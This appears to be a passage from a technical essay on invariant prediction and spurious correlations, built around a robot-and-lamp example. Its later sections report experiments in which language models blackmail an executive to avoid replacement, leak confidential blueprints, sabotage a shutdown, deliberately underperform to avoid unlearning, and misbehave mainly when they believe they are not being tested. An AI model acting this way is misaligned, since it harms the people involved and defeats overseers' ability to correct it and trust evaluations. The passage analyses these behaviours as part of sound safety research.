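| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL did slightly better than invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST, without using environment labels. On MCOLOR, it learned to use shape, the wrong feature. EIIL assumes that ordinary training prefers the spurious feature, and its success on Colored MNIST depended on this assumption, which happened to be true of that dataset.

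Lin and colleagues propose to replace the labels with other information about each case, such as the time, the place or a written annotation. Their method, ZIN, searches for a way to divide the data by this auxiliary information $Z$ that exposes as much instability as possible, while training a predictor to avoid unstable features. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the target that remains once $X$ is known, and $\rho(Z)$ for a division of the data based on $Z$. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the invariant features $X_v$ if two conditions hold:

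- For every division, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$, so no division adds information about the target once the invariant features are known.
- For every spurious feature $X_s$, there is some division for which $H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z))$ is clearly smaller than $H(Y \mid X_s)$, so that the feature's relation to the target visibly changes.

They also prove that ZIN fails if either condition is not met. The first condition rules out dividing the data by a direct cause or an effect of the target, such as the supervisor's complaints that made invariant causal prediction give a wrong answer. It also rules out dividing the data by the combination of features and target, or case by case, as EIIL does.

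In one experiment, models had to tell from photographs of faces whether a person was smiling, after training on data where smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN had no access to the gender labels, but it could use other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6 percent, the same as for ERM. With four it was 63.5 percent, and with seven 67.3 percent. Invariant risk minimization, which received environments based on gender, reached 75.0 percent. In another experiment, on classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN's accuracy in Africa, which the training data excluded, was 66.1 percent with location as auxiliary information and 62.5 percent with climate. Lin and colleagues explain the difference by the first condition, since climate itself carries information about the type of land cover.

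So an investigator can work without environment labels only if they know how the auxiliary information relates to the target. Invariant causal prediction also requires such knowledge, because the investigator must not use any effect of the target to divide the cases into environments. Bühlmann suggests clustering the cases by other variables or cutting a time series into blocks.

Even correctly labeled environments may not represent the full range. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, list conditions under which a predictor that is optimal in every training environment is also optimal in all others. One condition is that the training environments together cover every combination of causal and spurious features. They stress that nobody can verify such conditions with only a few environments.

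### From ordinary regression to the causes alone

The size of the expected changes matters as well as their kind. Bühlmann writes the case for using only causes as a worst-case problem. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all environments, however extreme, that neither act directly on the target nor change its mechanism. Among linear predictors with coefficients $b$,

$$\arg\min_b \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} E\big[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\big] = \text{the causal coefficients}$$

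A predictor that puts any weight on an effect of the target can have an arbitrarily large error, because environments in $\mathcal{F}$ can shift that effect arbitrarily far. This argument does not apply if the shifts have a limit.

Anchor regression covers the cases in between by putting a weight $\gamma$ on the part of the squared error that the environment explains. Bühlmann reports a theorem that this weighted error equals the worst-case error over all shifts whose mean square is at most $\gamma$ times that of the shifts in the training data. For example, $\gamma = 4$ protects against shifts twice as large as those in training.

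For a worked example, suppose we want to estimate the distance that the robot covered on a shift from its starting charge and the dust on its wheels. Measured from their averages, the variables are

$$\text{distance} := \text{charge} + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{dust} := \text{distance} + \text{floor} + \varepsilon_2$$

The charge, the two noise terms and the effect of the floor all have variance 1 in the training data. The floor differs between buildings. Dust is an effect of distance, so it is informative wherever the floors are similar and misleading on an unusually dusty floor. If the prediction puts weight $b$ on the dust, the best weight on the charge is $1 - b$, and the worst-case error is

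$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2$$

This is smallest at $b = 1/(2+\gamma)$, which gives the following results:

| Largest shift of the floor, compared with the training data | $\gamma$ | Best weight on dust | Worst-case error with that weight | Worst-case error of ordinary regression | Error with charge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 1 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Twice as large | 4 | 0.167 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
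| Three times | 9 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Ten times | 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 11.67 | 1 |

The best predictor gives dust some weight at every finite $\gamma$, but the benefit shrinks as the range of floors grows. At ten times the original shifts, using the dust improves the worst case by only 1 percent, while ordinary regression, which assumes the floors will stay as they were, has nearly twelve times the error of the predictor that uses only the charge. So when investigators don't know the range, overestimating it is much safer than underestimating it.

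Bühlmann suggests choosing $\gamma$ by deciding beforehand how much protection one wants, or by holding out some environments and picking the value that works best on them. If all variables are Gaussian, $\gamma$ also determines which percentile of the average squared error across the training environments the method minimizes. For example, setting it to about 3.8 minimizes the 95th percentile. The method protects only against the kinds of shift that the training environments contain. If every training building had the same floor, no value of $\gamma$ would protect against dusty floors.

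### How many reversed lamps are too many

For the robot that cannot see its gauge, the lamp is the only sign of a low battery. Suppose the battery is low half the time, and the lamp is right with probability $q$ whether the battery is low or full. On half the shifts the lamp is on, and a robot that follows it charges and expects 8.5. On the others it skips the charger and expects $9.5q + 3(1-q)$. Its average return is therefore

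$$\tfrac12 (8.5) + \tfrac12 (3 + 6.5q) = 5.75 + 3.25q$$

A robot that always charges gets 8.5 wherever the charger works.

| Building | Lamp is right | Return from following the lamp | Return from always charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% of the time | 8.675 | 8.5 |
| Lamp on a timer | 50% | 7.375 | 8.5 |
| Lamp reversed | 10% | 6.075 | 8.5 |

Following the lamp gains 0.175 in an ordinary building and loses 2.425 in a reversed one. If a share $p$ of the robot's shifts take place in reversed buildings and the rest in ordinary ones, it should follow the lamp only if

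$$0.175(1-p) > 2.425p, \qquad \text{that is, } p < \frac{0.175}{2.6} \approx 0.067$$

The lamp is worth following if reversed buildings make up less than about 6.7 percent of cases. If the only unusual buildings had a lamp on a timer, the threshold would be about 13.5 percent, because a random lamp does less harm than a reversed one.

A robot that maximizes its worst-case performance across buildings should always charge if the range includes even one reversed building, whatever the share of such buildings. It should follow the lamp if the lamp is right more than about 85 percent of the time in every building. Whether the robot should follow the lamp therefore depends on the range of buildings and on how it should weigh them.

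### Whether causal features predict better in practice

Real datasets contain many features like the lamp, and predictors usually do better with them than without them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared predictors that used only features judged to be causes of the target with predictors that used every available feature. They covered 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about subjects such as health, employment and education. In every task, the predictors with all the features were more accurate, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones. Restricting predictors to causes also did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains.

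This is strong evidence against a general rule that predictors should use only causes, but weaker evidence about large shifts, because the domains differed only as much as the available data did. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite arguments that many benchmarks favor ERM because their shifts leave the useful spurious correlations intact. Such results may mainly reflect how few environments in the benchmarks reverse those correlations.

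Zuo and Wang add another explanation, which is that datasets often omit some of the target's causes. Other features can then stand in for the missing ones. In their main example,

$$Y := C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X := C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and nobody observes $C_1$. The feature $X$ does not affect $Y$, but it carries information about $C_1$. The best prediction from $C_2$ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding $X$ reduces this to 1.5.

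Suppose we fit both predictors under these conditions and then change the environment. If something adds noise with variance $\delta^2$ to $X$, the error of the predictor with $X$ rises to $1.5 + \delta^2/4$, so including $X$ makes the prediction worse once $\delta^2$ exceeds 2. If the average of $C_1$ moves by $\delta$ instead, the error is $2 + \delta^2$ without $X$ and $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ with it. At $\delta = 4$, the errors are 18 and 5.5. The error of the predictor that uses only the observed cause grows much more under this shift, even though the target's mechanism has not changed. No fixed set of features is best for both kinds of shift.

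Their method chooses the features separately for each environment. Added noise raises the variance of $X$ and weakens its correlation with $C_2$, and an analyst can see both changes without observing the target. From many training environments, the method learns which changes like these mean that a stand-in feature has become unreliable, and it checks for them in each new environment. In simulations and two applications, it predicted better than methods with a fixed set of features, although the gain was small in one application, predicting income from census data.

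Zuo and Wang also prove that this cannot work if two shifts look the same in the observed features but call for different choices. The robot has this problem because its battery is low half the time. The lamp is therefore on half the time in both ordinary and reversed buildings, so watching it doesn't reveal which kind of building the robot is in. If the battery were low only 20 percent of the time, the lamp would be on 26 percent of the time in an ordinary building and 74 percent in a reversed one, and a few days of watching would be enough to tell them apart.

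Observing outcomes in the new environment helps more. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies linear predictors when there is plenty of data from an old environment and a few labeled cases from a new one. Causal knowledge supplies a list of feature sets that may be invariant, and the new cases help to choose among them. In its example, doctors predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new patients have a different range of skin tones, which changes one symptom, and nobody knows whether it also changes the other. Using the causes alone is safe, but adding the second symptom will probably improve the predictions if that symptom has not changed.

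Whether such knowledge helps depends on the *margin* $\Delta$, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with enough old data and a limited change in the features, a careful procedure can pick out the best candidate from about $1/\Delta$ new cases, apart from constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. They also prove that no procedure can reliably do it with far fewer. Simple cross-validation may need about $1/\Delta^2$. For a margin of 0.01, the careful procedure needs hundreds of cases, while cross-validation may need tens of thousands. In linear causal models, large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the environments differ greatly. This fits the dust example, where ignoring the effect of the target added little error and protected most when the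 shifts were large.

The robot can learn quickly because its margin is large. Suppose it assigns a 5 percent chance to its new building being reversed, so it follows the lamp. When the lamp is off, it skips the charger and fails 11.5 percent of the time in an ordinary building and 63.5 percent of the time in a reversed one. A single failure should raise its estimate to about 23 percent, well above the threshold of 6.7 percent, so it should start charging on every shift. From then on it learns nothing more about the lamp, because after a trip to the charger it finishes 95 percent of the time in both kinds of building.

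### Practical meanings of "spurious"

Researchers may call a feature spurious without having causes or environments in mind. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how machine-learning papers use the word. From the 713 papers their search found on spurious correlations and shortcuts, they randomly sampled 200 and kept the 49 relevant ones, then added 16 frequently cited papers, for a total of 65 in the first round of analysis. Very few relied on a formal causal definition. Bell and Wang identify four practical standards for calling a correlation spurious, which the table applies to the robot that sees the lamp but not the gauge.

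| Standard | Models should use correlations that | Does following the lamp meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | Yes, since the lamp carries information about the battery |
| Generalizability | hold for unseen data | Only if nearly all new buildings have ordinary lamps |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | Probably, since a technician without a gauge would look at the lamp too |
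| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | Yes, as far as the example goes |

In one case, a network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. It had picked up on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and the token's position differs slightly between hospitals. A critic could object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that the network would fail at a fourth hospital, that no doctor would diagnose this way, or that a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. All four are reasons to reject the network, so researchers seldom have to say which one they mean.

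The standards can also conflict. Bell and Wang note that the phase of the moon affects the tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between tides and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense, because changing one would not change the other, but it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. Conversely, an inherited disease might raise medical costs everywhere, but an insurer could still have good moral reasons not to use it to set prices.

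Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable depends on technical, epistemic and ethical judgments and is not a fixed statistical property. This describes well how researchers use the word "spurious", but it doesn't make every such judgment arbitrary. Relevance depends on the goal, and we can calculate it once someone states the goal, for example with the *value of information*. Generalizability depends on the range of environments. No test across environments could settle questions of human-likeness or harm to others, because these aren't questions about invariance.

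### Invariance over a stated range

Woodward's account of causal explanation, *Making Things Happen* (2003), gives the best reply to the charge of arbitrariness. It treats invariance as a matter of degree. A causal relation must hold under some interventions on the cause, but it need not hold under all of them or in all circumstances. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it until the weight is great enough to deform it. The claim that this relation holds up to five kilograms is relative to a range, but it is still true or false of the spring.

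This reply works well for the robot in several respects. The claim that the lamp is spurious is true or false only relative to a set of buildings, and for ordinary and reversed buildings it is true whatever anyone prefers. The 6.7 percent threshold is objective in the same way, because anyone who accepts the robot's returns and the two kinds of building will calculate the same number.

We can make some comparisons without choosing a range. The lamp predicts whether the robot finishes only because the lamp is correlated with the battery and the battery affects finishing. Any change that breaks the battery's effect therefore disturbs the lamp's relation to finishing too, unless two changes happen to cancel. Reversing the lamp disturbs the lamp's relation to finishing but leaves the battery's intact. The battery's relation holds under every change that the lamp's does, and under some others,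 so it is more invariant whatever range we prefer. Haavelmo made this point about confluent relations, which are never more autonomous than the relations they come from.

But in many comparisons, each link survives a change that breaks the other. For example, running the robot from a cable breaks the link between battery and finishing but not the link between lamp and battery, while reversing the lamp does the opposite. To call one link more invariant, we would have to decide which changes count for more, and we can't work that out from the two mechanisms.

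A range can also be objective but useless. If the range is all buildings where the lamp agrees with the battery 90 percent of the time, that agreement is invariant by definition. Someone whose robot fails in a reversed building could always say that the building was outside the range. The claim is worth testing only if someone states the range before the robot arrives and describes it without mentioning the result, for example as "all the buildings this company operates."

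How common reversed lamps are then becomes an empirical question, and answering it takes more buildings than most studies have. An investigator who inspected buildings at random and found only ordinary lamps would need 43 buildings, far more than two, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 6.7 percent of buildings have reversed lamps. The estimate also would not cover next year, when the company may buy different lamps.

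The range also does not determine how to weigh the buildings in it. If 3 percent of the buildings are reversed, a robot that maximizes its average return should follow the lamp, while a robot that guards against the worst case should always charge, even if both agree on every fact about the buildings. Claims about invariance are objective on Woodward's reply, but deciding what a robot should do also requires an attitude to risk, which has to come from the goal.

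How we judge behavior also depends on whose range of environments we use. If a robot has encountered only ordinary lamps, moving it to a reversed building is like disconnecting its charger without notice. Its first few missed trips show only that the observer tested it outside the range for which it had evidence.

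## Testing whether a trained system's drive survives a change of context

An experimenter who can run a trained system twice on one scenario, with a single feature changed, does not need to find two buildings that happen to differ. Developers already test text classifiers this way. They change "Mexican food" to "Indian food" in a restaurant review and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what a classifier must do to pass. Let $Z$ be the feature that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

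$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

This compares the outputs for each input separately, while invariant causal prediction compares whole distributions across environments. The analyst still has to choose $Z$, and Veitch and colleagues say the choice depends on the application.

### Signs of invariance in ordinary records

Usually only one version of each input exists, so nobody knows how a reviewer would have written about the same film if it had belonged to another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that should appear in ordinary data if a predictor ignores $Z$. These patterns depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

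Suppose a classifier predicts star ratings from film reviews, and genre should not affect its predictions. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. If 80 percent of romantic comedies and 40 percent of horror films get good ratings, a perfect classifier that responds only to the reviewer's verdict will predict good ratings for 80 percent of the comedies and 40 percent of the horror films. Its predictions are related to genre, although changing the genre words in a review would never change them. A test should therefore compare films with the same rating, among which the predictions should be unrelated to genre.

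Now suppose a classifier predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and the review's sentiment should not matter. The text causes the votes. People who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also vote more generously, which would link sentiment to votes. If detail and sentiment are unrelated, a classifier that looks only at how detailed a review is should give cheerful and gloomy reviews the same predictions overall. Comparing only reviews with the same vote would be a mistake here. A vague review that was voted helpful probably had generous readers, who tend to be book buyers, so among helpful reviews the vague ones will be more cheerful than the detailed ones.

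| How the data arose | What the records show if $f$ ignores $Z$ |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ among cases with the same label |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to $Z$ | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ overall |
| The input causes the label, and the sample includes cases because of their label and $Z$ | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ among cases with the same label, if the link between label and $Z$ is purely spurious |

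Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for violating one of two signs of invariance. In one experiment on clothing reviews, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an irrelevant variable. The label caused the text, so the penalty matching this causal structure compared reviews with the same label. With that penalty, altering the words changed 1.4 percent of predicted labels. The best result with the mismatched penalty was 2.8 percent, and that penalty lowered accuracy when it was strong enough to help. In another experiment, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. The mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swap than no penalty did.

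A predictor can show the right sign without being invariant. The signs concern distributions, so a change in $Z$ could raise some outputs and lower others without affecting the overall pattern. An invariant predictor can also fail to show the sign. In building A, the gauge-following robot's trips correlate closely with the lamp, although switching the lamp by hand would never change its behavior. The correlation arises because the shift schedule links the lamp to the battery, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes no such link between $Z$ and the parts of the input that $Z$ doesn't affect. Editing the scenario directly avoids this problem.

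### Four edits to a scenario

Counterfactual invariance covers only features that should make no difference. A drive also requires the right changes in behavior, so a test for a drive needs some edits that should change the action and some that should not. The following scheme is an inference from the work on invariance, incentives and agents, and is not an established test:

- A *surface edit* changes only wording or appearance.
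- A *cause edit* changes the value of something that affects which action is best.
- A *link edit* stops the action from producing the outcome.
- A *canceling edit* combines a change that would reverse the best action with another that restores it.

Suppose the robot sees its battery gauge, the lamp and a light that shows whether the charger is connected. At the start, the battery is low, the lamp is lit and the charger works. The table compares a robot that pursues the return with two robots that follow fixed cues.

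| Edit | Robot that pursues the return | Robot that follows the lamp | Robot that goes if the gauge reads low and the charger light is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Surface: someone switches the lamp off | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Cause: someone installs a full battery | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Link: someone disconnects the charger | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Canceling: someone disconnects the charger but leaves a charged spare battery beside it | Goes | Goes | Stays |

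If the robot can install the spare as easily as it can recharge, a trip is again worth 8.5 and staying is worth 3. The robot that follows the gauge and the charger light therefore fails the canceling edit, although it gave the right answer in every other row. No single edit is enough, because a robot that goes to the charger on every shift passes the surface and canceling edits, and one that never goes passes the cause and link edits.

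The predictions assume that the robot notices the edit and can act on it, and that the experimenter has named the goal beforehand.

### Game agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have tested reinforcement learning agents with edits like these, though they did not design the edits around this scheme. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known early experiments. *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent still acts capably in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

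In one version of the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places. This is a cause edit for an agent that seeks coins, so it should change the agent's route, but it is a surface edit for an agent that seeks the end of the level. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, which fits the second goal.

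An agent can collect many coins without seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run of the same experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so most of the successes probably came from running into the coin on the way. The agent also kept moving right past coins it had missed, which supports this explanation.

Running to the end could mean either moving right or seeking the wall that stood there. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the agent was moving right rather than seeking the wall. But the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, which makes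 it less clear what "the system's goal" refers to.

In a second game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. This is a cause edit, because a key still opens a chest but there are too few chests to make every key worth collecting. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

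In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it apparently responded to color more than to shape. Neither choice was clearly right, because the training target had been both yellow and a line. Calling the agent's choice a mistake requires knowing that the designer meant it to seek lines rather than yellow things.

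When an agent fails a cause edit, it may be pursuing another goal or no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing the probability of the agent's path if it is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, with the path's probability averaged over arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, the resulting probability of being goal-directed was above 0.999 for an agent that went to its goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that had only memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

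### Training that includes the edits

A drive is more likely to survive an edit if training included similar edits. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them in the rest of the level too.

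Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study how many such levels training needs. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for a stand-in goal, such as "go to the corner," does badly on the true goal, such as "go to the cheese." Levels with the cheese in the corner do not distinguish the two goals, so an agent could pass any number of them without seeking cheese.

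Ordinary training maximizes average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, ignoring the cheese lowers the average by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal. The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

Here $G$ is the expected regret of policy $\pi$ when levels come from the distribution $\Lambda$. An adversary looks for the levels where the policy's regret is highest, so if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving it away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return under any distribution of the permitted levels. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the level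 and that the reward is correct even in unusual levels.

They tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, which served as the stand-in goal. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison also trained agents on no distinguishing levels or only distinguishing levels. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

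| Grid world | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |

The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The regret-based methods usually needed less. With cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded at 1 percent. The most flexible adversary, which could make small changes to existing levels, succeeded at every nonzero share in all three worlds when it knew the best possible return in each level.

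When the adversary didn't know the best possible return, it had to estimate it from the highest score so far, and adversarial training then did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. High scores on distinguishing levels were rare there, so the adversary probably underestimated the regret. When training contained no distinguishing levels, an adversary could prevent misgeneralization only if its changes could create them. Someone therefore still has to make those changes possible, though they don't have to be listed.

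Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the trained agents in 122 versions of one maze, moving the cheese but keeping the walls and starting point the same. Agents trained with better methods, or on more distinguishing levels, found the cheese in a larger share of positions. A drive can thus survive some changes to a feature and fail under others, so moving the cheese only once would not show how wide a range of changes the drive survives.

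### Language models that face replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 language models as email assistants at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read company emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop the replacement. In a second scenario, the model could leak confidential blueprints to a rival company.

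The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions, which was usually to serve American interests. For five of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model committed the harmful act.

| Situation | Act | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Grok 3 Beta | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
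| Replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail | 96% | 96% | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| Replacement only | Blackmail | 86% | 73% | 0% | 51% | 66% |
| Goal conflict only | Leak | 57% | 100% | 99% | 37% | 73% |
| Neither | Either | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the threat or the conflict is a cause edit, because it removes a possible reason for blackmail. The zeros in the last row show that access to damaging information was not enough to make these models blackmail. GPT-4.1 also stopped blackmailing when only the conflict was removed, as expected if blackmail was a means to its assigned goal.

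However, when Anthropic removed the conflict, it also removed the instruction to pursue a goal, so either change could have caused the fall to zero. The row for goal conflict alone measures an act other than blackmail, so it doesn't show how much the threat increases blackmail.

Claude Opus 4's 86 percent rate is harder to explain by an assigned goal, because the emails said its replacement had the same goals and performed better. A drive to stay in operation would explain it. But some models distrusted the emails, and one wrote that the claim about shared goals "cannot be verified." If a model does not believe the claim, the edit has not removed the goal conflict.

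The leak scenario with no threat included a link edit. Anthropic made clear that leaking would not increase the model's influence at the company and that nobody would shut the model down, so leaking could not serve self-preservation. All 16 models still leaked in some runs. Claude Opus 4 leaked in 57 percent of runs, compared with 96 percent when it also faced replacement. So the models did not need a self-preservation motive to leak, although the threat of replacement may have made leaking more likely.

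Anthropic also replaced the assigned goal, testing eight goals in four opposing pairs. Claude Opus 4's leak rate ranged from 2 percent for putting ethical principles first to 84 percent for individual autonomy. A different goal changes which features are relevant, so this test is separate from the four edits. The nonzero rates for opposing goals suggest that the model was partly pursuing whatever goal it was assigned, though the wide range shows that the goal's content also mattered.

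Finally, Anthropic added direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96 to 37 percent, and leaking fell from 96 to 75 percent. A prohibition is a cause edit for a system that aims to follow instructions, so it should have stopped both behaviors in such a system. It should have made little difference to a system that cares only about its assigned goal. The observed rates fit neither description well and may reflect competing dispositions.

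### Shutdown and deliberate failure

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, provides a cleaner set of edits. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown that would interrupt a series of math problems. The DeepMind team built a similar environment, in which a program gives the model one problem at a time and then warns that asking for the next one will shut down the machine. The model complies only if it asks for the next problem immediately, so saving its answers first counts as a failure.

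| Version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance in 1,000 runs | Kind of edit, if the goal is to do what the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | None |
| The user says in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% | Cause |
| The user says that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% | Cause |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% | Surface |
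| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | Link |

The clearer instructions change what the user wants, or at least what the model can infer about it. The late shutdown is a link edit because avoiding it no longer helps the model finish its task. Resistance disappeared in both cases, which suggests that the model had resisted in order to finish the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run that used the clearest instructions or the late shutdown.

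Threatening to wipe the model would be a cause edit for a model with a drive to preserve itself. The threat made no difference, but this is weaker evidence because Google DeepMind added it only to instructions that already produced full compliance, where a weak preference for survival might not have shown. Adding it to the original instructions, or to the version with 84 percent compliance, would have been a more sensitive test. Full compliance in 1,000 runs rules out a failure rate above about 0.3 percent for that version, at 95 percent confidence, but does not rule out a higher rate under other wordings. Palisade's own clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's instructions in Google DeepMind's environment.

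A commenter on the post objected that the model may have recognized that avoiding shutdown is useful for its task but given more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, developers would have to add an instruction for every harmful means a model might find. Another commenter replied that the model's resistance can be explained by shutdown blocking this particular task, without assuming a general tendency to preserve itself. The link edit supports this narrower explanation, but it does not resolve the first commenter's worry about harmful means, because a model with a longer or more important task would have the same reason to resist.

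Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), study a different behavior, deliberate underperformance. A model read that if it scored above 50 percent on an arithmetic test, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn what it knew. DeepSeek R1, which can score almost 100 percent, scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6 percent. The low scores could come from a drive to be deployed or to avoid modification, or, at least for R1, from an attempt to do what the developers wanted. The instructions also said that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often concluded that they wanted a low score.

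Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence but kept the rule about scores. The rate fell to 4.2 percent for R1 in the more effective of two versions, and to zero for o3. They conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behavior. Confusion is a likely cause given their result, but the edits did more than remove it. In one version, models saw a heading with an instruction to ignore the section about consequences. In the other, they saw a changelog stating that the developers had removed the section so that models would not see it, though the policy still applied. Either edit could have made the consequences seem less important, which would also reduce underperformance in a model with a drive to be deployed.

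*Why Did My Model Do That*, a companion post on investigating models, rates counterfactual edits as its most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warns that their main difficulty is that it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed. It recommends combining several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide. *Model Incrimination* (2026) holds that a concerning action is not enough to establish misalignment, and provides six environments for practicing looking for the causes of such actions.

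### When the edit is "this is a test"

Telling a model that it is in a test is a link edit, not a surface edit, if the model cares about being replaced or retrained. This is true even though the emails, the executive and the available actions stay the same. If the scenario is fictional, blackmail will not stop a real replacement, and the developers may retrain a model that they catch misbehaving. A model that cares about these outcomes therefore has to change its behavior to pursue its goal.

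Consider a constructed system that gains 10 from a harmful act in a real deployment and loses 10 if its developers catch it in a test. If it gives probability $t$ to being in a test, the act is worth

$$10(1-t) - 10t = 10 - 20t$$

It will commit the act only if $t$, the probability it assigns to being in a test, is below one half. Otherwise it behaves exactly like a system that would never do harm, so good behavior in an obvious test is weak evidence about behavior elsewhere.

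Designers want a model to avoid harmful acts whether or not it believes it is being tested. A system whose goal rules out blackmail itself, regardless of what blackmail would achieve, could meet this requirement. For that system, "this is a test" really is a surface edit. But designers would not want a model to ignore every such statement. If an engineer truthfully says that a database is a test copy, an assistant has good reason to be less cautious about deleting it. Designers therefore have to specify the particular acts for which they want invariance.

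Anthropic measured the effect of this belief by telling Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

| What the model stated | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

The difference is large, and its direction is worrying because it suggests that tests may underestimate harmful behavior. But the experimenters didn't assign the model's belief about whether the scenario was real. The model's own reasoning determined which group each run fell into, and something in that reasoning, such as taking the threat seriously, could have led the model both to conclude "this is real" and to blackmail. Dividing shifts by the supervisor's complaints had the same flaw. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what it believes.

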